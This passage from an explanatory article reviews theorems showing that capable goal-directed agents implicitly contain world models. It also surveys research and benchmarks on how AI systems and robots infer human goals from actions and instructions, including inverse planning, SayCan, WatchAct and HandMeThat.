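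The exemption also shows what was missing from an older result, the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but the fixed response could be the same action in every state, which few people would call a model.

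### Recovering the model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. An algorithm then offered the agents bets slightly simpler than those in the proof and estimated the transition probabilities from their choices. The table shows the average error for ten agents at each level of experience.

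| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents did not meet the theorem's main assumption. At every depth and level of experience, they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the formula guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still recovered a good approximation of the environment, so in this small environment at least, doing well on average was enough. The researchers also measured the greatest depth, n, at which each agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. As n increased, the approximation's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would predict.

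Deeper goals made little difference beyond a depth of about 100, while more experience helped a great deal, probably because the agents' own knowledge was the limit. Ten thousand random steps give an agent roughly 100 tries at each of the 100 combinations of state and action. With 100 tries, an estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the smallest error in the table.

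However, each agent in this experiment learned an explicit world model from its wandering and used it to plan. The researchers hid that model from the algorithm, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one. The evidence for that comes from the proof.

### Randomness and hidden states

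The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet would pick the better alternative half the time, so it would always get at least half the best possible chance, but its choices would reveal nothing about what it knew. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that choose at random. For 50 pushes of the drawer, with P at 0.5 and d at 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

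Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. In the original proof, "at most 20 times out of 50" covers more than 100 trillion sequences of results, and the agent must handle them all as one goal. A simpler bet covers just two sequences, such as three latches in a row or ten failures in a row. An agent that is good at these simpler bets already reveals the transition probabilities, so the theorem applies to less capable agents than it first seemed to.

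The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because nothing in these goals limits how long the agent may take. After placing its bet, a robot in a completely dark kitchen can move at random until it has pushed the drawer 50 times, which will eventually happen. The robot has to know how often the drawer latches, but it doesn't have to know its own location or notice that it has reached its goal. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it might also fail if slow success counted for less. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent with a limited view has to keep track of what it can't see.

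*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with that problem more directly. The agent bets on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions. If it does well on average, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets. Suppose the kitchen looks the same on two evenings, but on one the cook finished the milk and took out the rubbish. A robot that reliably bets correctly on whether it will see milk when it opens the fridge must remember something that differs between the two evenings.

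Nayebi asks for good performance only on average, which is more realistic than asking for it on every goal but weakens the guarantee. Even when the agent can see everything, part of the possible error depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink as goals get longer. Nayebi also stresses that the agent only has to distinguish situations that its goals test, so a robot that never has to bet on the milk can forget about it.

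### When the environment changes

So far the goals have varied while the kitchen has stayed the same. Richens and Everitt had already proved a related theorem about agents that keep one goal while their environment changes (*Robust agents learn causal world models*, 2024). They showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what causes what as well as what tends to go together.

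An oven with a temperature display illustrates why this is a stronger requirement. In normal use, the display always matches the oven, and a transition model can predict both perfectly without representing which one controls the other. But if the display gets stuck at 180 degrees, a robot has to know that the oven's heat causes the reading, not the reverse. Richens and colleagues later concluded that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

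Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To keep making good judgements, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose one change to the environment makes one decision best, and another change makes a different decision best. If the first change happens with probability p and the second happens otherwise, the agent switches decisions at some value of p. Richens and Everitt can use many such switching points to reconstruct the causal model, including causes the agent never observes directly. If the agent makes small errors, the reconstruction may miss weak causal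 links.

This theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines how well it does. Because of the second condition, the theorem covers a doctor who assesses risk but not one who treats patients, nor a robot that moves pots. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this condition, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the theorem to series of decisions.

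Neither kind of theorem guarantees that an agent can work out what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi shows that even a perfect transition model generally doesn't determine the answer. For example, a robot may know exactly how often a glass falls when the robot brushes past the shelf, and how often one falls when it doesn't. If the robot brushes past and a glass falls, it still may not know whether that glass would have fallen anyway.

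### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the information exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Their theorem relies only on the agent's choices, so it can't show what produces them. Beckmann and colleagues could show that their taxi model used its map, because when they changed the map inside the network, the taxi turned differently.

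An obvious objection is that a lookup table could satisfy the proof, which needs only a small set of bets for each transition. The experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a table of 100,000 entries could store the right first move at 50 thresholds for each combination. Someone could then extract an accurate transition model from the table, although the table never predicts anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count the table as having learned a world model.

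However, the table would fail at any goal outside the set. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no real agent could store an answer to each, so an agent that handles them all has to work out its choices from something more compact. It is reasonable to expect this to be a model the agent uses, but the theorem does not prove it.

Conversely, an agent's poor choices can hide an accurate world model that probes of its internal activations would find, as happened with the taxi model.

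The theorem also doesn't specify how an agent acquires this knowledge. An agent could learn the transition probabilities by pushing drawers, watching videos or reading repair manuals. The theorem is therefore not evidence that text is insufficient. Supporters of embodiment would have to show that text leaves out transition probabilities the agent needs for its goals. The theorem also doesn't show that text prediction alone produces a capable agent, because it assumes an agent that already succeeds.

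Real kitchens don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they have no fixed list of states and they change over time, as when a drawer wears out. Richens and colleagues think acting well in more realistic environments probably requires more of an agent, which is plausible but unproven.

### From "tidy up" to a formal goal

The agents in these theorems never have to work out what somebody wants. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out, earlier theorems about world models assume the agent is given its task or told how the environment has changed. This 2026 paper examines what an agent must remember without that information, when it can observe only its own history.

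Richens and colleagues write goals in a formal language that defines exactly which sequences of states and actions count as success. In one of their examples, a robot must eventually reach the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher at the next step. A cook who says "tidy up" hasn't defined success this exactly, so someone or something has to turn the words into a formal goal before the theorem can apply.

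The theorem does not protect against a wrong translation of the human's goal into a formal one. If the formal goal is to return every object to its starting place, a robot with a failure rate of zero will put the knife back in the drawer even if it still has onion on it.

Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse planning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Because their method needs the goal as an input, an observer can't use it to work out what an agent or a person is trying to do.

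Richens and colleagues also list social cognition among the abilities that a world model can support. But the theorem requires an agent to model a person only if that person is part of the environment's state. If the state includes the cook, the robot may have goals such as getting the cook to hand over a pan. It then has to learn how likely the cook is to do so when it holds out its gripper, and how likely when it beeps.

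That knowledge is about the cook's behaviour, and the robot could have it without representing what the cook wants. People also don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. The robot can't see the cook's wishes, and a cook who responded helpfully to the first beep may respond differently to the tenth. Nayebi's result covers hidden states, but only those that affect the bets. If all of a robot's goals concern where objects end up, and the cook never interferes, the robot doesn't have to distinguish a cook who minds finding a dirty knife in the drawer from one who doesn't.

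## How an agent infers a goal from a person's actions

A cook who hates finding dirty knives in the drawer usually washes a knife before putting it away. An agent that can predict what people do when they want something can also reason backwards, from what they do to what they want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this reasoning its standard mathematical form, as a theory of how people understand one another. It is Bayes' rule applied to goals:

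P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior over goals, and P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The agent multiplies the two for each goal it is considering, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To calculate a likelihood, the agent needs a world model and an assumption about people. From the world model, it can work out how far each action would help someone with a particular goal. The assumption is that people act roughly sensibly, so they usually choose actions that help. Its usual form is the *softmax* rule:

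P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) measures how good action *a* is in state *s* for someone with goal *g*. It is often the negative of the cost of reaching the goal that way. The sum runs over every action *b* the person could have taken. The number β sets how reliably people choose well. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the best action.

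Suppose someone clearing out a cupboard can either take out the next packet or turn on the oven, which would waste one step. If each step costs 1 and β is 3, the rule gives a probability of about 0.05 that they turn on the oven. If β is 1, the probability is 0.27, so the agent would learn much less from seeing them do it.

### The baking example

Suppose a person takes out flour, then a cake tin, then turns on the oven. The agent considers two goals, baking a cake and clearing the cupboard, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. The table shows how its estimate changes. Starting from the priors, each row multiplies the previous products by the new likelihoods.

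| Action | Likelihood if baking | Likelihood if clearing | Product for baking | Product for clearing | Probability of baking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Takes flour | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| Takes cake tin | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.031 | 0.83 |
| Turns on oven | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.0016 | 0.985 |

Turning on the oven is the strongest evidence because a baker is 14 times as likely to do it as someone clearing the cupboard. A baker is only twice as likely to take out the flour. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, so an action that is very common under both goals gives the agent almost no information. Baker and colleagues give the example of a head chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which would help with either a frittata or a soufflé.

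The agent's conclusion also depends on its prior. If the kitchen is full of moving boxes, the agent might start with a probability of only 0.05 for baking. The same three actions would then raise that probability to 0.20 after the cake tin and 0.78 after the oven. The agent has to get its starting value from earlier experience or from what people have written about kitchens, because it can't get it from watching the person.

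### What the person could have done instead

The sum in the softmax rule includes actions the person did not take, so the agent has to know what the alternatives were. The likelihood of 0.25 for the flour would be about right if someone clearing the cupboard was equally likely to start with any of four things in it. If the flour was the only thing in the cupboard, someone clearing it would almost certainly take it. Taking the flour would then lower the probability of baking from 0.5 to about a third.

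Baker and colleagues found that when people infer an agent's goal, they consider the actions it could have taken but didn't. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze and told them it was an alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each destination was. In one maze, a solid wall blocked the direct way to B, so the shortest routes to A and B both went around it. While the dot was going around the wall, viewers rated A and B about equally likely. In another maze, the wall had a gap, but the dot took the same route around it. Viewers rated B less likely in this maze, because an alien heading for B could have gone through the gap.

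Seeing the options a person passed over is one of the main benefits of sharing an environment with them. Someone describing the scene in writing might mention that a person took the flour, but would rarely add that they reached past the pasta and the rice to get it. An agent in the room can see the pasta and the rice. A good video might show them too, but the agent in the room can also open the cupboard and check what is in it.

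The person may also know that the agent is watching. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a method for choosing animated characters' movements so that a viewer who reasons by inverse planning will infer the intended goal. A cook could similarly help a robot infer the goal, for example by setting the flour and the cake tin side by side before looking for the eggs.

### Mistakes, changes of mind and false beliefs

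People do not always head straight for one goal. Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops and runs back the other way. She might be acting erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished one errand and set off on the next. The researchers built a model for each explanation. They also tested a simple rule in which the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards. In the first of three experiments, the model that allowed goals to change matched viewers' ratings best.

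The softmax rule treats mistakes as random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that this covers unsystematic errors but not other kinds of imperfect rationality. For example, someone who plans only a few steps ahead may mix the batter before noticing that there are no eggs, then put everything away. Each step was sensible when the person took it, although the whole sequence looks odd.

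*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. Its program infers the person's partial plans along with the goal, and extends those plans with each new action. The program did better than earlier Bayesian methods, and inferred goals accurately even from attempts that failed or doubled back. This is useful for an assistant because people need help most when their plan is going wrong.

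A person can also act sensibly on a false belief. Suppose the cook goes to an empty cupboard for flour because nobody said it had run out. An agent that assumes the cook knows what is in the cupboard will look for some other reason why the cook opened it. Baker and colleagues made this assumption to keep their model simple, but they sketched a fuller version in which the observer infers beliefs and goals together.

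*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes that future agents should have a *mental world model* of the user alongside a model of the physical world. The mental world model would represent the user's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions, and keep short-term intentions separate from long-term goals. For example, an agent could represent both that the cook is looking for flour and that the cook wants a cake ready for a birthday. Meta has not tested a system with this model.

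### Inferring the intention before acting

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes FISER, a system that treats the person's intention as a hidden variable. In the paper's main example, a woman who is tidying a room asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Her request does not name the object, but the robot has seen her put several books into a box, so it can infer that she is collecting books and look for one on the sofa.

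FISER works in two stages. In the first, which Wan and colleagues call social reasoning, the system uses the person's past actions and request to work out the robot's specific task, such as handing over a particular book. In the second, embodied reasoning, it plans the robot's movements. A small neural network learns to infer intentions from actions by training on episodes for which the researchers know the person's intention, whereas classical inverse planning calculates how someone with each possible goal would act.

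The researchers tested FISER on HandMeThat, a set of simulated household episodes told entirely in text, with four levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of requests each system fulfilled, with and without a separate step for inferring the person's intention. For the GPT-4 Turbo figures, the researchers adapted the prompts to the task.

| What it takes to interpret the request | People | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | Small network | Small network, intention first |
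|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it is unambiguous | 100 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 89 |
| The person's earlier actions | 80 | 25 | 36 | 55 | 74 |
| Earlier actions and choice of words | 40 | 13 | 18 | 36 | 52 |
| A good guess, as the evidence is insufficient | 30 | 9 | 17 | 38 | 43 |

Inferring the intention first helped both models whenever the request was ambiguous. The small network outscored people on the two hardest levels, but it had trained on many episodes from the same simulation and could learn what the simulated people usually wanted, so this probably doesn't mean that it understands people better than people do. When Wan and colleagues added a step that inferred the person's wider plan, the network's score on the hardest level rose from 43% to 51%, but its score on unambiguous requests fell from 89% to 72%.

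### Finding the candidate goals

In the baking example, the agent had only two goals to choose from. Even if the person had been making salt-dough ornaments, the agent would have concluded that they were almost certainly baking a cake. An agent in a home therefore has to come up with plausible goals as well as compare them.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) uses two video-language models, which take video and text as input, to infer a person's intention. One generates possible intentions from a video, and the other picks the most plausible. Rahimi and colleagues call this forward-inverse modelling, after theories that people imagine possible outcomes and then reason backwards to the intention. Both models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with further training. Neither explicitly calculates how likely each action would be under each goal.

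On IntentQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about why people in videos do things, the selecting model was right 85% of the time, compared with 78% for people. The answer options help a great deal, since a GPT model that was not given the videos got 52%, while random guessing among the five options would get 20%.

Without answer options, performance was much worse. The full two-stage system scored about 20 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, roughly the same as a version of Qwen3-VL without the extra training. For similarity in meaning, it scored about 35, while the version without extra training scored 41. These measures can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently, but the scores give little reason to think that IntentVLM has solved the problem of inferring goals without answer options. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person is not deceiving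 anyone or attempting the impossible, which lets them treat goals and intentions as the same thing.

### From a hint to a movement

A robot also has to turn an inferred intention into movement. In *IntentionVLA*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to do this. They had GPT-4o write out, step by step, what a person probably meant by an instruction in a given scene. They combined this reasoning with the positions of the objects and the robot's gripper, and trained the model to produce a short summary, such as "move forward right to phone", before acting.

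The researchers then gave a robot arm direct instructions, such as "Put the phone on the charger", and indirect ones, such as "My phone is out of battery". Each scene contained five objects, of which only two mattered. The table shows average success rates over six tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | Direct instruction | Indirect instruction |
|---|---|---|
| IntentionVLA | 48% | 45% |
| π0 | 30% | 20% |
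| ECoT | 22% | 17% |
| CogACT | 42% | 7% |

Comparing the two columns helps to separate failures to infer the task from failures to carry it out. CogACT could often do the task when given direct instructions, but rarely inferred it from a hint. IntentionVLA did almost as well with hints as with direct instructions, so most of its remaining failures probably had more to do with handling objects. Its success rate fell to 30% when the hints used wording it had not seen in training, which suggests that it had partly learned particular phrases.

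When Chen and colleagues left the intention examples out of training, the success rate for indirect instructions fell from 45% to 28%. Leaving out the spatial examples instead lowered it to 32%. There were few attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. IntentionVLA infers intentions from what the person says and what is on the table, not from what the person has been doing.

### WatchAct

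*WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots can use what they have seen a person do. In its motivating example, a robot has to put away spice jars that someone has left on the counter.

WatchAct, published in June 2026, contains 3,000 test cases covering 14 kinds of task. Each case combines a video of a real person moving objects around a table, an instruction, and a matching scene in a robot simulator. The videos last 24 seconds on average. GPT-5.1 wrote the tasks and the filming instructions, people acted them out, and the researchers checked every case by hand. Some tasks depend on noticing an event, such as the person shaking one of the cans. Others require the robot to copy or reverse a series of actions, interpret a gesture, correct the person's mistakes, or finish a job.

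Li and colleagues scored planning separately from execution. To test planning, they gave a vision-language model the video and the instruction and asked for a list of simple commands (pick, place, open and close). A program then checked the plan without a robot, either by simulating its result or, if the order mattered, by comparing it with the correct plan. To test execution, they gave a robot policy the correct plan and let it control a simulated arm. Finally, they tested the two together.

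The best planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a correct plan in 36.8% of cases, compared with 97.1% for people. The best policy, π0.5, completed 21.5% of tasks when it received correct plans, while the other three policies completed fewer than 2%. Together, Gemini 3.1 Pro and π0.5 completed 16.3% of tasks. In a smaller test on a real robot arm, planning and execution combined succeeded 14% of the time.

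If planning and execution had failed independently, the combined system would have completed only about 8% of tasks. It did better because tasks that were easy to plan also tended to be easy to carry out. This was partly because longer tasks were harder both to plan and to carry out. As the correct plan grew from two actions to six, OpenAI's GPT-5.4's planning score fell from 37% to 7%, and π0.5's success rate with correct plans fell from 37% to zero.

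The next table gives planning scores for some of the tasks. In the two intent tasks, the model has to interpret a gesture or work out what an ambiguous phrase refers to.

| Planner | Interpreting gestures | Ambiguous references | Copying actions | Noticing a changed state | Putting things back | All 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0% | 43.1% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
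| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.1% | 31.2% | 24.5% | 53.5% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 20.4% | 32.8% | 60.6% | 36.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6% | 18.1% | 33.4% | 54.6% | 34.2% | 27.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 32.4% on the intent tasks, compared with 95.0% for people. GPT-5.4 interpreted gestures much better than GPT-5.1, so progress can be quick. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

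In WatchAct, putting things back means returning objects to their original positions, so a plan that put a dirty knife back in its drawer would pass.

### Failures of perception and failures of inference

A low score on an intent task could mean that the model identified the person's actions but inferred the wrong goal, or that it failed to identify the actions correctly. WatchAct does not measure these two errors separately, but its other results suggest that perception accounts for much of the difficulty. Copying a person's actions does not require inferring their goal, yet the best model did it correctly in only about a third of cases. The gesture tasks also require fairly little inference about goals. In one, the person points at an object and then at a drawer, and the hard part is probably identifying what the person is pointing at.

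Showing the models more frames of the video helped only slightly. GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 31.5% to 34.5% when it received four frames per second instead of one, and eight frames brought no further gain. Spatial perspective mattered more, with GPT-5.4 scoring 11 to 20 percentage points lower when instructions described positions from the person's point of view ("on the human's left") than when they used the camera's. This failure to understand the scene could be mistaken for a failure to understand the person.

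A cleaner test would give a model an accurate description of everything the person did. HandMeThat comes close because its episodes are in text, so the model doesn't have to perceive the scene. GPT-4 Turbo still fell from 80% on unambiguous requests to 36% on those that depended on the person's earlier actions, even when it inferred the intention first. Wan and colleagues attributed 36% of its failures on the second kind of request to bad planning, 31% to a wrong intention and 23% to redundant help, such as handing over something already in the right place. So at least this model, which is old by the standards of late 2026, does sometimes fail to infer the goal.

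*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scored models on each stage from seeing to acting in 590 simulated household scenes. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table and goes out, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The model has to describe what happened, infer that Alice is looking for the apple and thinks it is still on the table, decide how to help, and list the actions. GPT-4o got 2.9% of the actions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 2.5%, while a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task got 15.4%. People got only 26.3%, so the scoring was evidently strict, probably because an answer had to match one particular list of actions.

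The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In a kitchen scene, a model might predict that the person would clean the kitchenware, when they were searching for something someone else had taken. In a bedroom, it might predict that the person was tidying the bed, when they were only picking something up from it. When a man in a wheelchair tried to reach a distant cup, GPT-4o wrongly inferred that he wanted to open the fridge.

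The models may have failed to infer these goals because they missed what the person did. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' descriptions of the videos often left out the person's movements, their direction and the order in which things happened. In Bayesian terms, a model that has missed the person's actions has no likelihoods with which to update its prior, so its best guess is whatever people in kitchens and bedrooms usually do.

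## What text teaches about human goals

Much of what a model knows about people's usual goals comes from text. A camera above the stove might record a cook taking a cake out of the oven five minutes early, but not that the last cake came out dry or that the cook wants this one to be soft in the middle. People often write such things down. Recipes explain what a step is for, messages between friends describe plans, and etiquette guides set out what hosts owe their guests.

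Complaints are especially informative about goals that people leave out of their instructions. Someone who writes "I asked him to clear out the fridge and he threw away my sourdough starter" has recorded the instruction, the mistake and the unstated goal of keeping the starter. A video of the same event would show only a man emptying a jar into a bin. People seldom state such goals in advance because they don't think of them until somebody makes a mistake.

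An agent that infers goals by inverse planning can get much of what it needs from this material. A model trained on craft websites can add salt-dough ornaments to the two goals in the baking example, a cake and a cleared cupboard. It can also estimate that cakes are much more common, and its training data includes the fact that ornaments need a lot of salt.

Suppose the agent rules out clearing the cupboard and starts with a probability of 0.95 for a cake and 0.05 for ornaments. The cook then pours out a whole cup of salt. If one cake baker in a thousand and eight ornament makers in ten would do this, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.00095 for a cake and 0.04 for ornaments, so the probability of ornaments rises to about 0.98. The agent could have learned the candidate goals, the prior and the likelihoods from reading, without seeing anyone make an ornament, but it still has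 to perceive that the cook is pouring out a cup of salt.

### Multiplying usefulness by feasibility

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system that combined knowledge from text with a robot's own experience. The paper starts with the problem that language models suggest things a robot can't do. For example, a model asked for help with a spilled drink might recommend a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room, and a model asked how a robot would fetch an apple might suggest going to a shop.

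SayCan's robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Google's language model PaLM estimated how probable each description was as the next step in answering the request. A *value function* then estimated, from the robot's camera image, how likely the skill was to succeed at that moment. The researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed. SayCan multiplied the two:

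score = P(useful next step | request, steps so far) × P(success | current state)

The robot carried out the skill with the highest score. The system then added that skill's description to the text and scored all the skills again, repeating the process until "done" had the highest score. Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing to the task.

The table shows two steps in responding to a spilled drink, with invented numbers. At first the robot can see a drink can but no sponge.

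| Skill | Useful, step 1 | Can succeed, step 1 | Score, step 1 | Useful, step 2 | Can succeed, step 2 | Score, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.595 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| Pick up the can | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

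With the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, while the value function alone would rate picking up the can as highly as going to the table. Combining the two leads the robot to find a sponge first, then pick it up once it is standing in front of one.

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen. Human judges rated its plan correct for 84% of them, and it carried out 74% successfully. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. A policy given the whole request, without a language model to break it into steps, completed none of the 101.

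Some requests only implied a goal. When a person said they had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple, although soda and chips would also have fit the request. The robot's skills contained nothing about exercise or health, so this preference must have come from the language model.

The language model also caused 65% of the errors. It tended to stop long tasks too early and had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. The value function predicted whether a skill would succeed, not whether anyone would like the result, and the language model received no picture of the scene. A robot like this might be 95% likely to succeed at putting an oniony knife in the drawer, and only the language model's score could stop it, even though the language model had no way to detect the onion.

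### After SayCan

In later systems, the component that interprets the request also uses information about the scene. Vision-language-action models do this within one network. Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to critique a vision-language model's description of the scene and generate questions for it about details the task depends on, which vision-language models often miss. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) uses a single world model to predict both the results of actions and the intermediate goals that an instruction implies. In a test world where the shortest paths curve around deadly hazards, this system succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 30% for an agent that copied demonstrations.

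Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, trained one model to do several jobs that SayCan had divided up. It learned to identify objects, plan steps, predict whether an action would succeed and judge whether it had reached a goal. On simulated household tasks it succeeded 83% of the time, against 75% for a version without most of this training. Success fell by about nine percentage points without the training on the effects of actions, and by about two without the training on recognising the main goal. However, the tests supplied the sub-goals and an expert route between locations, so the model had to work out only how to handle the objects.

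### Checking a goal and finding one

Bang and colleagues also tested general-purpose models without further training. The table gives results for five models from 2025 on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. The last column gives the overlap between the model's box around an object and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Model | Main goal reached or not | Sub-goal reached or not | Locating objects |
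|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 94.8% | 80.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 73.8% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8% | 65.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6% | 66.8% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 80.2% | 60.8% |

According to the supplement to *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, the model in the "goal recognition" test received the main goal in words, along with pictures, a description of each sub-goal already achieved, the actions completed so far and a list of visible objects. It then had to answer the question "Have you reached this main goal?" It did not have to work out what somebody wanted, so the results don't show that these models understand goals very well and have trouble only with seeing.

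The right answer was "yes" half the time, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The "no" cases came from earlier moments in the same runs. If the goal was to rinse a mug and put it in the coffee maker, and the list of achieved sub-goals ended with the rinsing, a model could answer correctly without using the pictures. The questions about sub-goals didn't include this list, which may be why every model did worse on them. The scores for locating objects use a different scale, and one as low as 1.5% could partly reflect trouble with the required coordinate format. In a second simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the main goal fell to 64%, while the other four models scored between 87% and 96%.

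Checking whether a goal has been met is easier than discovering the goal, because someone else has already done the hardest part, which is describing it. To check whether a kitchen is tidy, a robot compares that one description with the room. If it instead watches a cook wipe the counter, it has to come up with the description itself, and "wipe the counter", "clean the kitchen" and "get ready for guests" may all be true. It also has to choose the one it can use to work out how to help.

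A list of possible answers removes much of this difficulty. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) introduces a test of whether an assistant on a wearable device can infer what its wearer wants without being told. The recordings, from 348 people, include what the wearer saw and heard, digital information, and earlier context. Fung and colleagues report that the best model chose the right goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When the models had to propose goals themselves, only 55% of the proposals were relevant. IntentVLM's scores also fell sharply without answer options, so the difference is probably not specific to one test.

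### Weighing what the person did

A model might choose the right goal from a list because it has followed the person's actions, or because that goal is the most plausible even without them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations by varying how many of the actions a model can see. A model that relies only on plausibility shouldn't become more accurate when it sees more actions.

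The test used standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. Each model received the rules, the starting state, an average of about 14 possible goals, and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. It had to assign each goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied. The answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

For comparison, the researchers used a program that relies on *landmarks*, which are actions that anyone pursuing a goal must take at some point. Turning on the oven is a landmark for baking a cake. The program scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that it has observed:

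score(goal) = landmarks observed / all landmarks for that goal

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Actions observed | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 |

GPT-OSS, a fairly small model that anyone can download, used the evidence almost as well as the landmark program. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5, often gave no usable answer. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models integrate evidence while others keep relying on prior knowledge of the world.

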